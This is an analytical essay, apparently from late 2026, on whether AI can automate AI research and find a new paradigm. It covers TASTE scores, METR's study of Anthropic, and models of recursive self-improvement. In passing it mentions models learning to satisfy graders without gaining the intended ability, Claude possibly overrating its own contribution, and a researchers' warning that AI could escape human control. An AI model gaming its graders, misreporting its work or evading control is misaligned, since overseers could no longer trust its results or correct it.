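Baig, Joren and Benton tested this kind of judgement directly in *TASTE* (August 2026). They gave models 92 pairs of proposals for AI safety research and asked which in each pair was better. The best model agreed with experts' labels 60% of the time, compared with an estimated 77% for people. In November, Sarah Wang tested three newer models and reported in *GPT-6.2 Astra scores below chance on TASTE* that two scored near chance and one below it.

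Someone who guessed on all 92 pairs would have about a 95% chance of scoring between 40% and 60%. The best model's score in August was therefore barely better than guessing, and Astra's score in November doesn't mean that it had become worse. But a model with human-level judgement would be unlikely to score as low as either did. Models had meanwhile made extraordinary progress in mathematics, but there is no sign that this progress improved their scores on this test.

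The labels record experts' opinions of the proposals, which imperfectly predict which research would succeed. For *The Ideation–Execution Gap* (2025), Si, Hashimoto and Yang had 43 researchers carry out ideas from people and from an AI model. Reviewers had rated the AI's ideas highly as proposals, but after seeing the results they lowered their ratings of those ideas much more than their ratings of the human ones. The model dates from 2024, so the study is weak evidence about the quality of AI ideas today, but it shows that experts can misjudge a proposal.

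*Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, a study from the same month as TASTE, gave a much better impression of AI agents as researchers. Chen Yueh-Han and colleagues had agents at Anthropic look for ways to reduce ten kinds of bad behaviour in small open models, including deception and sycophancy. The agents reduced all ten, and their best methods beat ideas from 28 experienced human researchers.

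The two results are compatible because the agents were working on failures that they could measure. If one idea in 20 works, an agent that tests 100 ideas chosen at random has a 99% chance of finding at least one that works. Someone who can run only one test has a 5% chance with a random choice, and has to rely on judgement to improve it. Running many small experiments can therefore make up for poor taste in choosing them, but that isn't possible when each test takes a year or uses most of a company's chips.

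### Does skill carry over to work that is hard to check?

The same difference affects training. Software can grade a proof in minutes, while mathematicians may need decades to see whether a question was good. Ord points out that without good tests of question-asking, developers have no reliable way to reward it. Models would have to learn it from mathematical texts, or as a by-product of learning to prove things. In a post that Mowshowitz quotes, Yudkowsky wrote after the Riemann proof that the methods behind it should "make AI very good at anything you can definitely test", which leaves open how good they will make AI at everything else.

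Some skill learned in one subject carries over to others. In *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?* (2025), Maggie Huan and colleagues trained a model with 14 billion parameters only on mathematics. The model also improved in other fields when they used reinforcement learning, but it often lost ability elsewhere when they trained it to imitate worked solutions. Most of the tests outside mathematics also had definite answers, so the study shows that skill can transfer between subjects but not that it extends to matters of judgement.

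METR's November results are mixed. Models were improving on tasks that are hard to score, but they still designed evaluations that METR's staff found useless. The improvement could have come from practice at judgement as well as from practice at mathematics and programming. TASTE is the clearest evidence against strong transfer, though it is one small test in one field. Overall, skill learned on checkable work probably helps with less checkable work, but much less than it helps with other checkable work.

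Developers can sometimes turn judgement into a checkable task, so they may not have to rely on transfer from other tasks. Jiaxin Wen and colleagues collected pairs of published AI research ideas whose results were known and trained a model to predict which idea in each pair had worked better. *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models* (2025) reports that this system was right 77% of the time on papers published after its base model's training data ended. On questions about natural language processing research, it scored 64%, compared with 49% for human experts. OpenAI's o3, which had no such training, did no better than guessing.

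This suggests that models' poor judgement is partly due to how they are trained, and that extending present methods could improve it. The approach works best when results arrive quickly and people agree on how to measure them. It would be much harder to use for judging the value of a new branch of mathematics, because there are few past examples and their importance took generations to become clear.

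### Inventing concepts

Ord regards the opening of new fields as the most important work in the history of mathematics. New fields gave people the language to ask questions that nobody could have stated before. He notes that someone could have explained the main ideas of curved and higher-dimensional geometry to Euclid in an afternoon, by drawing in the sand. Yet mathematicians took another two thousand years to think of them, and the obstacle was not a lack of computing power or background knowledge.

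Yuan Cao, a former DeepMind scientist, argues that language models can never produce original ideas on their own. He told Transformer that a model is like a very dense net, which still has holes however finely its developers weave it. A trained model can recombine what it has stored, but its architecture and weights are fixed. Cao thinks people can form ideas outside their existing network of concepts because they keep changing that network. His company, Unreasonable Labs, combines language models with a symbolic system that is meant to do the same.

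The company's demonstration does not establish this. An engineer asked its system for a 3D-printed sheet that was strong, flexible and light, and it proposed a layered lattice covered in scales, like a butterfly's wing. When a writer and an editor at Transformer separately gave Claude Opus 4.8 the same problem, it produced something similar that looked passable to them, though neither is an engineer. Scientists had been publishing papers on such lattices for decades, so the idea was not new.

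Cao's argument also has a logical gap, because a system with fixed rules can express concepts that nobody had when its designers built it. Lean's rules stay the same while mathematicians use it to define new objects in terms of earlier ones. A frozen model can likewise write a new definition into its context and then reason with it, as Astra did when it made up a shorthand for the ARC-AGI-3 games. Recombination is therefore less restrictive than it sounds, because a new concept can be a combination of old ones. The hard part is recognising which of the countless possible definitions are worth having, which takes the same skill as choosing a good question.

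A weaker version of Cao's claim still holds. If a model with fixed weights invents a concept, it doesn't absorb it as a mathematician would after years of use. Its developers could, however, train the next model on that concept.

Mathematical results from 2026 haven't settled whether current models can produce original ideas. The quasi-Riemann proof is consistent with Cao's view because it uses known concepts, but it shows that AI can solve a problem without new concepts even when mathematicians thought they were essential. Nobody has yet identified a concept invented by AI that mathematicians have widely adopted. This is only weak evidence that AI can't invent such concepts, because these models are only months old and people usually take years to adopt a concept.

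A variant of Hassabis's Einstein test would be more informative. Researchers could train a model only on text from before 1940 and see whether it invents information theory, which Claude Shannon founded in 1948 with a formula for the average information in a message:

H = −Σ p log₂ p

where p is the probability of each possible message. A fair coin toss carries one bit, and a coin that always lands heads carries none. A model trained on so little text would be much weaker than today's, so if it failed, the reason might be a lack of general ability. If it succeeded with its weights frozen, Cao would be wrong.

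## Could AI do the research that finds what is missing?

An AI that cannot edit Patel's videos or invent a branch of mathematics might still discover how to build one that can. Developers would then need only a system good enough at AI research to find the next method, a much narrower requirement than outperforming experts at nearly everything.

Even if LeCun is right that no language model will ever be superintelligent, a language model might design an architecture that is. Superintelligence would then still require a new approach, but scaling current models would be enough to find it, and this could happen long before human researchers would have found it themselves. Automating research would help much less if finding the missing idea takes a kind of judgement that current models lack.

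Recursive self-improvement is a loop in which AI helps build better AI, which then helps more. Good's "ultraintelligent machine" of 1965 would have run the whole loop alone. In 2026 people still choose the goals while AI does a growing share of the work, so the evidence is mostly about this early, assisted stage.

### Patel's argument from mathematics

In his essay of 13 November 2026, Patel begins with how quickly models improved at mathematics. In 2023 they could not reliably add four-digit numbers, and in 2024 they could barely solve any problems from a high-school competition. In 2025 they reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, and in 2026 they solved a Millennium Prize problem. Two years before the essay, Patel had asked Amodei why models that knew so much about so many fields never connected ideas from them to make discoveries, something they now do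 in mathematics.

Patel then argues that grinding through a long list of unglamorous ideas would be worth much more in AI research than in mathematics. Mathematicians mainly want to understand things, and Patel thinks that inventing group theory mattered far more than settling most individual conjectures. AI companies mainly want to know whether a change makes training more efficient or a model smarter, and they can find out by trying it, without knowing why it works. Patel notes that deep learning has advanced for about fifteen years without much new theory.

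Patel also thinks that many good ideas could come from combining existing ones. Before 2017, researchers already knew that attention could carry information across long sequences and let more of the training run in parallel. Sholto Douglas, an AI researcher and friend of Patel's, argues that people could have invented the transformer two years earlier. An AI system that had read all the existing research and could work without rest might have done so.

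If Patel is right, AI could match the best AI researchers while remaining poor at most other jobs. Its discoveries would then make later models better at those jobs.

The ingredients of the transformer were available before it was invented, but a machine might not have picked them out. In 2015 attention was one of many promising ideas, and the others are easy to overlook in hindsight. Checking an idea also takes more computing in AI research than in mathematics. A proof checker needs minutes on an ordinary computer, while a new architecture needs at least a small training run, and a result from a small run may not hold in a large one.

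Where the task is clear, the evidence supports Patel. Anthropic repeatedly tests its models by asking them to speed up a piece of training code. According to Tom's Hardware, Claude Opus 4 made it about three times as fast in May 2025, and the unreleased Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast in April 2026. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* claims that Claude can match or beat skilled people at carrying out a well-specified experiment. But it also reports large gaps in Claude's judgement about which goals to choose, and describes these gaps as what separates today's AI from a system that could design its own successor.

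### Can researchers measure what is missing?

Cindy Wu objected on X that Patel had skipped the hardest step. Someone has to decide what to score before an AI can improve the score. A company that wants a model to be a good colleague, for example, must turn that vague aim into tasks that software can grade, and the model may then learn to satisfy the grader without becoming a good colleague. Wu considers turning fuzzy concepts into measurable ones "most of the game of making AGI". It requires carefully made data and practice environments, and she thought Patel had assumed that AI would produce those too.

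Patel replied that good measures already exist. One is a model's loss on text that its developers kept out of training. Others would apply to any kind of AI, such as how fast it masters an unfamiliar video game, how many open mathematical problems it solves, or whether it can work out general relativity after reading only texts from before 1700.

He added that better learning methods tend to be useful well beyond the task researchers developed them for. Researchers designed the transformer for translation, and it turned out to be good at predicting text and generating images. Developers first worked out how to train reasoning models on school mathematics and simple programs. His study with Han also convinced him that pretraining text had improved through work that required expertise only in machine learning, so an AI that was good at machine learning could do that work too.

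Patel's reply is more convincing for pretraining than for post-training. OpenAI's o3 had almost the same loss as GPT-4o but was far more capable, so a researcher who watched only the loss would have missed the improvement. The test with unfamiliar games is also narrower than it looks. GPT-6 Astra mastered the ARC-AGI-3 games, yet Patel says GPT-6 still can't do his video editor's job. Wu warned about scores like this, which can rise a long way before the ability people wanted appears.

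However, human researchers face the same difficulty, and they have made progress with imperfect measures, replacing each one when models became too good for it to be useful. Some of the proposed missing abilities are fairly easy to measure. A tester can measure continual learning by comparing a model's scores with and without memory of earlier tasks, and sample efficiency by counting how many examples the model needs to learn a skill. An automated researcher could work directly on both. Research taste would be harder, because it can take years to find out whether someone chose a good question.

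### How much of the research AI does already

OpenAI and Anthropic both published figures on the use of AI in research in September 2026. By mid-August, OpenAI's research division was running 3.1 agent workdays for every human workday, counting eight hours of agent time as a day. *OpenAI now runs 3.1 AI-agent workdays for every human research day* (Popular AI, 2026) points out that this measures how long agents run, not what they discover. Eight hours spent on a failed idea add as much to the figure as eight hours that lead to a useful finding.

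Spending rose steeply too. According to Patel, the top tenth of OpenAI's researchers by usage each used about $1,000 worth of coding agents a day at the start of the summer and more than $7,000 worth a day by the end of August. Udinmwen reports that some were using $23,000 worth a day by November. These figures measure input, and OpenAI expected overall progress to rise more slowly because research has many other possible bottlenecks.

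Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* reports that Claude "leads" about 26% of the company's AI research and development, up from less than 1% in February. According to IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), "leads" means level 4 on a scale that Epoch AI proposed, which runs from level 0, with no AI involvement, to level 5, with no human involvement. At level 4, Claude does most of the work from a high-level instruction and people supervise. None of the work had reached level 5, but Claude was at least a collaborator in more than 90% of it.

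To get these figures, Anthropic took about 15,000 tasks from its internal records for July and sorted them into 542 categories, some nested inside others. Claude then investigated how people and AI had carried out each kind of task, and a separate copy of Claude assigned the level. If Claude tends to overrate its own contribution, the second copy could make the same mistake. That would distort the July figures more than the change since February, provided Anthropic used the same method in both months.

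Leading 26% of the work is different from speeding it up by 26%. If the figure is roughly a share of working time, and those tasks now took no time at all, the whole would go

1 / (1 − 0.26) = 1.35

times as fast. Any larger gain must come from the other 74%, where people still do more of the work.

The amount of code written is a worse guide. Anthropic's engineers were adding about eight times as much code per person as in earlier years, but Anthropic said this almost certainly overstates the real gain in productivity. The loop depends on whether better models arrive faster, which METR tried to find out.

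### METR's study of Anthropic

METR studied Anthropic from the inside from 12 August to 29 October 2026, with the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff. They held about fifteen interviews and examined internal data on benchmark scores, training compute, staff numbers and the use of AI. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) also reports that METR took no payment but used Anthropic's models for free, mostly for data analysis. METR saw scores for unreleased models but did not try those models itself.

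The main public evidence is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. METR found that Anthropic's scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did from March 2024 to October 2025, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

The interval understates the uncertainty. Brinsa (2026) explains in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that it allows for errors in each model's score but not for the choice of models or for assumptions about how hard the benchmark tasks are. Other reasonable choices gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and most of these choices fitted the data about equally well.

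When METR included models from all developers, the estimate fell to 1.4. METR gave two possible reasons. Anthropic's earlier scores may have understated how good its models were, making the later rise look too steep, or other companies may tune their models to benchmarks more than Anthropic does. The lower figure is more relevant to the field as a whole, because Anthropic could speed up partly by catching up with its competitors.

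Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that someone who looked only at public models could argue that scores jumped once, with the Mythos models, and then rose at the old rate. The unreleased models make that hard to defend. Scores may still have jumped once and then risen faster than before. dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, redrew METR's graph and found that a jump followed by a rate 1.63 times the old one also fitted well.

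Most of the METR team judged that Anthropic was improving its models at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as before, though they would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 times or 3 times.

METR then guessed that AI had caused about 80% of the acceleration. It was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the explanation. In late 2025 other factors had probably played a large part, and one researcher named hiring as the biggest. Another said that people used to skip some experiments because each idea took a day or two to implement, and that with AI they now tried far more of them. But companies use computing power for experiments as well as for training their final models, so ruling out training compute does not rule out Tadepalli's argument that more compute for research explains much of Anthropic's acceleration.

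The 80% is the study's least certain number, and Anthropic's own staff disagreed about it. It is also the most important number for recursive self-improvement, because if most of the speed-up came from new staff or more chips, it would not grow as the models improved.

Readers cannot check it, because Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information and removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Anthropic told METR that it was removing details "that could accelerate other AI developers". It removed estimates of algorithmic progress, measures of progress during training, forecasts for future models and details of possible bottlenecks. METR reported that it saw no bottleneck likely to prevent further acceleration, but readers cannot check that either.

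Sam McCandlish, the Anthropic co-founder responsible for its scaling policy, acknowledged that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, but defended them as commercially necessary. That is plausible, because a list of what made research faster would be valuable to a competitor. The full evidence might not have settled the matter either. METR wrote that much of it had several plausible interpretations, and that Anthropic's researchers were also unsure how to combine it.

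METR had reasons to be both generous and strict. It depends on companies for access, and admitted that it could lose access later if it criticised redactions. One team member declined a job offer from Anthropic, and a colleague without that conflict reviewed the person's work. METR has criticised Anthropic before. In May, METR (2026) found that the company's February risk report did not adequately support its conclusions about automated research, partly because the report left out the possibility that AI could greatly speed up research before fully automating it.

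The study measured how fast Anthropic was improving its existing type of model. It gives no example of an AI finding a new architecture or learning method. METR found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of training without people, though researchers described "signs of life" there. The study is good evidence that AI can speed up improvements to the current method, but weaker evidence that it could find a replacement.

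### How much faster are the researchers?

If AI has doubled the speed of progress, it must have sped up researchers by much more. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in the study, calculates this in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026).

Effective compute grows through more training compute and better algorithms. If only the algorithms improve faster, they have to improve at more than twice the old rate to double the growth rate of effective compute. Cotra estimates they would have to improve about 2.5 to 3 times as fast, and widens the range to 2 to 3 because nobody knows the exact acceleration or how much of it is due to AI.

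Researchers also need chips to test their ideas. Cotra assumes that labour and experiment compute matter equally, so that progress is proportional to the square root of each. With the same chips, making progress two to three times as fast takes four to nine times as much labour. Faster progress also uses up the easy ideas sooner, so she estimates that keeping up the new speed takes about ten times as much labour.

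Cotra compares having ten times as much labour to putting every researcher in a bubble where ten days pass for each day outside. Hiring ten times as many staff would not be equivalent, because large teams get in each other's way.

She found it striking that Anthropic's staff gave a similar figure. On average, they estimated that the best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work. But they answered by emoji in informal Slack polls, and METR treated the results as very loose evidence. In April, Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* had already raised doubts about a smaller claim, asking what question the staff had answered and how long they had spent on it.

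The 26% figure also makes a tenfold gain look high. Even if the work that Claude led in August had taken no time, the remaining 74% would have had to go 7.4 times as fast for a tenfold gain. That is possible, because Claude collaborated on most of that work and had improved by October. If the real gain was smaller, either progress had not doubled or something besides AI was contributing more than METR thought.

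If the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year, as Cotra writes in the subtitle. Whether it compounds depends on whether researchers improve faster than the problems get harder.

### When does the loop sustain itself?

Let A be the efficiency of the best algorithms, so that A doubles when the same result takes half the computing power. Let R be the total research effort of people and AI. A simple model makes the growth rate of A proportional to

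R^p / A^q

The exponent p measures how much progress speeds up with extra effort. If p is 1, doubling the effort doubles the speed. When researchers duplicate each other's work, p is lower. The exponent q measures how quickly ideas get harder to find as algorithms improve.

Once AI does all the research, better algorithms also provide more researchers. When A doubles, the same chips can run twice as many AI researchers, so R rises in proportion to A. Substituting A for R makes the growth rate proportional to

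A^(p − q)

If p is greater than q, each improvement takes less time than the last. If p is smaller, each takes longer, even though the researchers keep getting better. If the two are equal, progress continues at a steady exponential rate.

Suppose the first doubling of A takes 12 months. Each later doubling takes 2^(q − p) times as long as the one before it. That factor is 1.41 with p = 0.5 and q = 1, so each doubling takes longer than the last. With p = 1 and q = 0.5 it is 0.71, and the doubling times shrink so fast that the formula gives infinitely many doublings within about 41 months. Algorithms can't become infinitely efficient, so this can't actually happen, but it shows why people call such a process an explosion.

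Computing power for experiments makes the condition harder to meet. In Tadepalli's model of software progress, labour has an exponent of only 0.55. If the supply of chips is fixed and only labour rises with A, research effort rises as A^0.55, and growth accelerates only if

0.55p > q

With p = 1 and q = 0.5, the loop still passes, but barely. Each doubling then takes 3% less time than the one before, instead of 29% less.

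| Doubling of A | p = 1, q = 0.5 | The same, with fixed chips for experiments | p = 0.5, q = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 12 months | 12 months | 12 months |
| Second | 8.5 | 11.6 | 17 |
| Third | 6 | 11.2 | 24 |
| Fourth | 4.2 | 10.8 | 34 |
| Fifth | 3 | 10.4 | 48 |
| All five | 34 months | 56 months | 135 months |

The limit may be less severe in practice. Companies keep buying chips, and more efficient algorithms reduce the compute that some experiments need. A better researcher can also learn more from each experiment. But R rises in proportion to A only when AI does all the research. While people still choose the experiments, faster AI adds to the ideas they have yet to review.

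Nobody knows p and q well, but we can estimate their ratio from a period when people did the research and progress was steady. If A grew at a constant rate, the effect of more effort must have just cancelled the effect of ideas getting harder to find, so p/q equals the growth rate of A divided by the growth rate of R. Suppose A tripled every year. If research effort doubled each year, the ratio is log 3 / log 2, or about 1.6, and the loop can run away. If effort grew sixfold each year, the ratio is about 0.6, and it can't. The estimate therefore depends heavily on what counts as research effort. Counting staff gives slower growth in effort than counting the chips they use, so it gives a higher ratio and makes a runaway loop look more likely.

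### Naam's estimate and the replies

Naam estimates that the loop would have to be five to ten times stronger to sustain itself. His estimate is for full automation, so replacing the last human researchers would not be enough. In terms of the formula, this loosely means that p would have to be five to ten times larger relative to q before progress stopped slowing down.

His reasons are that keeping up the present pace takes exponentially more resources, that better AI may be needed just to maintain that pace, and that OpenAI's figures suggest a weak feedback loop. At OpenAI, each doubling of token use per researcher was associated, on average, with only about 7% more experiments. That is a very small gain, though the extra tokens may have improved the experiments without increasing their number.

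Naam, who published in September, also wrote that there was no sign of runaway acceleration. METR's results six weeks later weaken that part of his case because they included models the public had not seen. The results also surprised some people who follow the subject closely. According to Mowshowitz, the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected AI to speed up progress by a factor of only 1.15 to 1.3 during the year.

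But a doubling of speed doesn't show that p is greater than q. R rose sharply when companies first gave AI agents to their researchers, and the formula predicts faster progress after such a rise whatever the value of q. One year of data can't show whether progress will then keep accelerating, as it would if p were greater than q, or slow down again as ideas get harder to find.

A loop that can't sustain itself could still produce a burst of progress. In the slow example, with p = 0.5 and q = 1, if automation suddenly multiplied research effort by ten, progress would be about 3.2 times as fast at first and then slow. Algorithms would become 16 times as efficient in 27 months instead of 87. If the missing method lies within that range, AI could find it even though Naam is right about the loop. If it lies much further off, the burst will fade before anyone reaches it.

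Smith, who published Naam's essay on his blog, doubts that the question matters much in practice, because he expects the AI of 2040 to look godlike whether or not an explosion happens in 2027. This is a reasonable reply to anyone who expects little change because of Naam's estimate. It is much less relevant to Patel's forecast, which depends on most of the progress arriving before 2030.

The formula has a more basic weakness for the question of what is missing, because it assumes that progress is smooth and that more effort always brings more efficiency. That assumption suits the many small improvements that have driven algorithmic progress so far, but it may not suit a missing idea. If models can't recognise a good new learning method among thousands of bad ones, a hundred times as many AI researchers might make the present method much more efficient without getting any closer to the new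 one. The poor results on TASTE are a reason to take this possibility seriously. Patel's answer would be to test all the candidates, which works for methods that show their advantage in small experiments.

### The September warning

On 28 September 2026, more than 20 researchers warned that automating AI research could cause an "intelligence explosion", compressing years of progress into months or less. They included the Nobel laureate Geoffrey Hinton, Bengio, OpenAI's Pachocki, Anthropic's Clark, Eric Horvitz of Microsoft and Dawn Song of Berkeley and Meta. All wrote in a personal capacity, for the Cambridge Programme on AI Science & Policy. *The window for action may close* (Stan, 2026) reports that they fear AI could change society faster than people can adapt, escape human control or weaken the checks on those in power. They want governments to prepare before an intelligence explosion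 begins, because it may be too late afterwards.

The researchers cite tentative extrapolations in which AI could carry out months-long AI research projects by mid-2028. OpenAI hopes to have its automated researcher at about the same time, by March 2028. With AI that capable, a single company could run the equivalent of millions of top human researchers, but they would have to share the company's chips. The table shows how much that can slow them down.

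The warning deserves to be taken seriously because people who build these systems signed it alongside critics such as Bengio, and Pachocki and Clark can see data that outsiders can't. But the warning and METR's study both draw on Anthropic's records, including the 26% figure, so the warning doesn't independently confirm the study. The signatories wrote only that an explosion could happen, and they could agree on that without agreeing about scaling. Hinton and Bengio can fear automated research whether it leads to bigger language models or to something else.

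Outsiders may find out late if the loop does speed up, because companies use their newest models internally before releasing them. Anthropic's public report in August described a significant speed-up from AI, but less than a doubling. According to Brinsa, the private version was more hesitant, giving a central estimate just below two that was more likely too high than too low, while adding that the true figure could plausibly exceed two. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of the indicators in the private version. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the July models was low, but said those models might already have crossed the company's early-warning threshold. METR published the review in November, nearly four months after the models it concerned.

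## How long would a new approach take?

The blogger Scott Alexander argued in *New Paradigms Won't Save You* (Astral Codex Ten, May 2026) that even if language models can never become AGI, there is a substantial chance that researchers will find the necessary new approach within five years. He was disputing the conclusion that superintelligence is too far off to worry about, which is common among people who believe that scaling and every extension of it will fall short and that automated researchers won't quickly find what is missing.

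### Alexander's estimate

Alexander first asks how new the approach has to be. He traces the path to today's models through neural networks in the 1950s, multi-layer networks in 1967, modern deep learning in 2010, the transformer in 2017, chatbots trained on human feedback in 2022 and reasoning models in 2024. He treats these as an evolutionary tree and asks where the branch leading to AGI will split from the one leading to language models. LeCun would keep deep learning but replace the language model, which might take an advance as big as the transformer. Marcus wants to combine deep learning with something else, which might take an advance as big as deep learning itself.

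Alexander estimates the wait using Lindy's law, a rule of thumb that something will last about as long again as it already has. Astral Codex Ten's *The Sigmoids Won't Save You* illustrates the rule with a geyser. If all you know about geysers is that this one last erupted ten minutes ago, another eruption within the hour is likely. If it last erupted 100,000 years ago, an eruption within the hour is very unlikely, because you would have to have arrived just at the end of a very long cycle.

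The law follows from assuming that we are at a random point in the wait between two breakthroughs. Let T be the years since the last one and f the fraction of the wait that has passed, which could equally well be anything from 0 to 1. The whole wait is T/f, so more than t years remain whenever f is less than T/(T + t). The chance that the next breakthrough takes more than t years is therefore

T / (T + t)

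This equals 75% when t is T/3, so there is a 25% chance of a breakthrough within a third of the time since the last one.

| Size of advance needed | Years since the last one (T) | 25% chance within | 50% chance within | 75% chance within |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning models (2024) | 2 | 8 months | 2 years | 6 years |
| The transformer (2017) | 9 | 3 years | 9 years | 27 years |
| Deep learning (2010) | 16 | 5 years | 16 years | 48 years |
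| Multi-layer networks (1967) | 59 | 20 years | 59 years | 177 years |

Alexander uses the middle two rows, which give a 25% chance of a new approach within three to five years. He points out that this is about as soon as many believers in language models expect AGI anyway. He doesn't emphasise that they also give a 25% chance of waiting more than 27 or 48 years, depending on the row. His argument is a reason not to be confident that a new approach is far away, but it gives no reason to be confident that one is near.

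### Weaknesses in the estimate

The result depends heavily on which past advance the next one has to match. *Bathing Machines and the Lindy Effect* raises this as a general problem with the law, since whoever applies it must decide what counts as the thing being dated. Small changes in dating matter little. Starting deep learning in 2012, when a neural network won a major image-recognition contest by a wide margin, moves the 25% point from 5.3 years to 4.7. But if AI needs an idea as basic as the multi-layer network, the 25% point is 20 years.

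A reader of Astral Codex Ten complained that Alexander was making a statistical argument from a single data point. Another found it strange that the expected wait for a breakthrough like the transformer grows as time passes, doubling to 18 years if none has come by 2035. A third defended this by comparing it to a video game in which defeated enemies sometimes drop a particular item. A player who doesn't know how rare the item is should expect a longer wait after every failure, because each failure is evidence that it is very rare.

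The reader who had found the growing forecast strange accepted this, but replied that we aren't totally ignorant about AI, because we know about earlier breakthroughs and the gaps between them have been shrinking. On Alexander's list, the gaps since 1967 are 43, 7, 5 and 2 years. That trend is weak evidence too, since people remember recent advances in more detail and so may list smaller ones.

Other assumptions change the estimates of long waits more than those of short ones. *The Lindy Effect*, by skybrian, summarises a paper that recommends thinking about hazard rates, meaning the chance that something happens in the next moment if it hasn't happened yet. In Alexander's formula the hazard rate is 1/(T + t), so the yearly chance of an advance like the transformer is about 11% now and half that after nine more years without one. If the rate instead stayed at one breakthrough every nine years,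 the 25% point would be 2.6 years and the 75% point 12.5 years.

*Technosignatures longevity and Lindy's law* (2024), a paper on how long signals from alien technology might last, uses another version of the law, in which the average remaining time is proportional to the age. If the two are equal, the chance of waiting more than t years is (T/(T + t))². That gives a 25% chance of waiting 1.4 years or less, and a median wait of 3.7 years. So Alexander's three years is a reasonable early estimate if one advance as big as the transformer is enough.

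It might not be. Hassabis speaks of "one or two big ideas", and someone who accepted all the objections to current models would want better learning from experience, better world models and better judgement about research. If AI needs two independent breakthroughs and researchers look for both at once, the chance of having both within t years is

(t / (T + t))²

If superintelligence requires two advances like the transformer instead of one, the 25% point moves from 3 years to 9 and the median from 9 years to about 22. The delay would be shorter if one discovery helped researchers make the other, and longer if they couldn't start on the second until they had the first.

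Ideas may also get harder to find. Alexander replies that fields usually gain researchers as they age, which keeps the time between advances roughly constant, and that the field of AI has gained researchers at an unprecedented pace. He also expects AI systems to speed up the search, so he regards the law's estimates as an upper bound on the wait.

The extra researchers help only if they are looking for something new, and most of them work on language models. Chollet has complained that OpenAI set back progress towards AGI by five to ten years, because it started excitement that drew attention from other ideas and led the big laboratories to stop publishing their best work. Alexander himself says that companies won't risk pursuing new approaches while scaling works. He expects that if it stops working, they will spend a few months trying existing proposals, and then progress will resume. This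 would require at least one of those proposals to be good enough.

### The transformer as a precedent

Most of the transformer's parts existed before 2017. In 2003 Bengio and colleagues built a language model that learned to represent each word as a list of numbers, which let it apply patterns learned from one word to similar words. By 2014 researchers were building translation systems out of recurrent networks, which process a sentence word by word and carry forward a running summary. These networks were slow to train because each step had to wait for the one before. The summary also tended to lose information about early words. That year Dzmitry Bahdanau and colleagues added attention, which let the network draw directly on the most relevant words in the original sentence.

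According to *Neuron Makers*, Jakob Uszkoreit was convinced that a model didn't need to read in sequence at all and could look at every word at once. He and seven others at Google built the transformer on that idea. Each token produces a query q, a key k and a value v, all of which are lists of numbers. The output for token i is a weighted average of the values,

Σ wᵢⱼ vⱼ, with wᵢⱼ proportional to e^(qᵢ·kⱼ/√d)

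where d is the length of the query. The query of the word "it" can match the key of the noun it refers to, however far back the noun is, so that noun gets most of the weight. Because the calculation for one token doesn't depend on the result for another, the chips can do them all at the same time during training.

Sholto Douglas claims that the transformer could have been invented two years earlier, in mid-2015. Attention was public by then, but Microsoft researchers didn't publish residual connections until that December. These connections carry information past each layer and make deep networks much easier to train. A similar technique had appeared in May, so Douglas's claim is plausible, but the inventors would have had to combine ideas almost as soon as they came out.

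*You Could've Invented Transformers*, on Gwern Branwen's website, presents an imaginary history of the transformer in which each step fixes a defect in the last. It calls the move to queries, keys and values the trickiest step, and says the real inventors got there by "a huge amount of trial-and-error". If the parts of the next approach already exist, the transformer's actual history suggests that putting them together could take two or three years. If a part is missing, that history is a much weaker guide to how long the new approach would take.

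ChatGPT came more than five years after the transformer. Alexander says that most of this time went into scaling up, which companies would not have to repeat. The larger transformer that Google trained in 2017 took about 2.3 × 10^19 operations, and GPT-3 took about 14,000 times as many. A gigawatt data centre could now perform all of GPT-3's training operations in about 20 minutes. A new approach that ran well on existing chips could therefore get from a small demonstration to a very large training run much faster than the transformer did.

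Scaling was only one cause of the delay. Alexander also lists training on human feedback, which developers had to work out before they could make a good chatbot. Google also refused to release its transformer-based chatbot, Meena, because of safety concerns. Huxiu's *Transformer奠基人Noam Shazeer离开Google加入OpenAI，担任架构研究负责人* (2026) reports that this refusal led Shazeer to leave in 2021 and found Character.AI. Safety concerns might also make a company hesitate over a new approach.

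### Could a long wait end in a sudden jump?

Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, believes that language models will never become superintelligent, which frightens him. In 2025 he said that a different, brain-like method would probably arrive in 5 to 25 years. That is close to the middle half of Alexander's range for something like the transformer, 3 to 27 years, although both ranges mostly reflect ignorance. Byrnes expects that once the method starts to work, it will go from unimpressive to superintelligent in at most two years, perhaps within a single training run.

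Byrnes starts with the cortex, the folded outer layer of the brain. It has roughly 100 million repeating units with a broadly similar structure, and he thinks they all run one general learning algorithm. He argues that this algorithm can't be enormously complicated, because people have only about 25,000 genes, which also have to specify the rest of the body. Yet people invented farming, computers and rockets with the same brain design. Byrnes infers that intelligence has a fairly simple core that language models lack. He guesses that a system with that core could learn to human level on roughly one gaming graphics card, using a thousandth of the computing power used to train language models in 2022.

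Byrnes expects this jump because he thinks language models become useful early by copying what people have written, while a brain-like system would have to learn from scratch, as DeepMind's AlphaZero did when it learned chess by playing against itself. For years, language models would be better at everything the new system could do, so few people would notice it. Byrnes thinks that by the time it surpassed them, nearly all the hard work would be done, and superintelligence would take at most about 30 more person-years of research. This jump doesn't require AI to improve itself. It would be more dangerous if it came later, because there would be more chips to run copies on.

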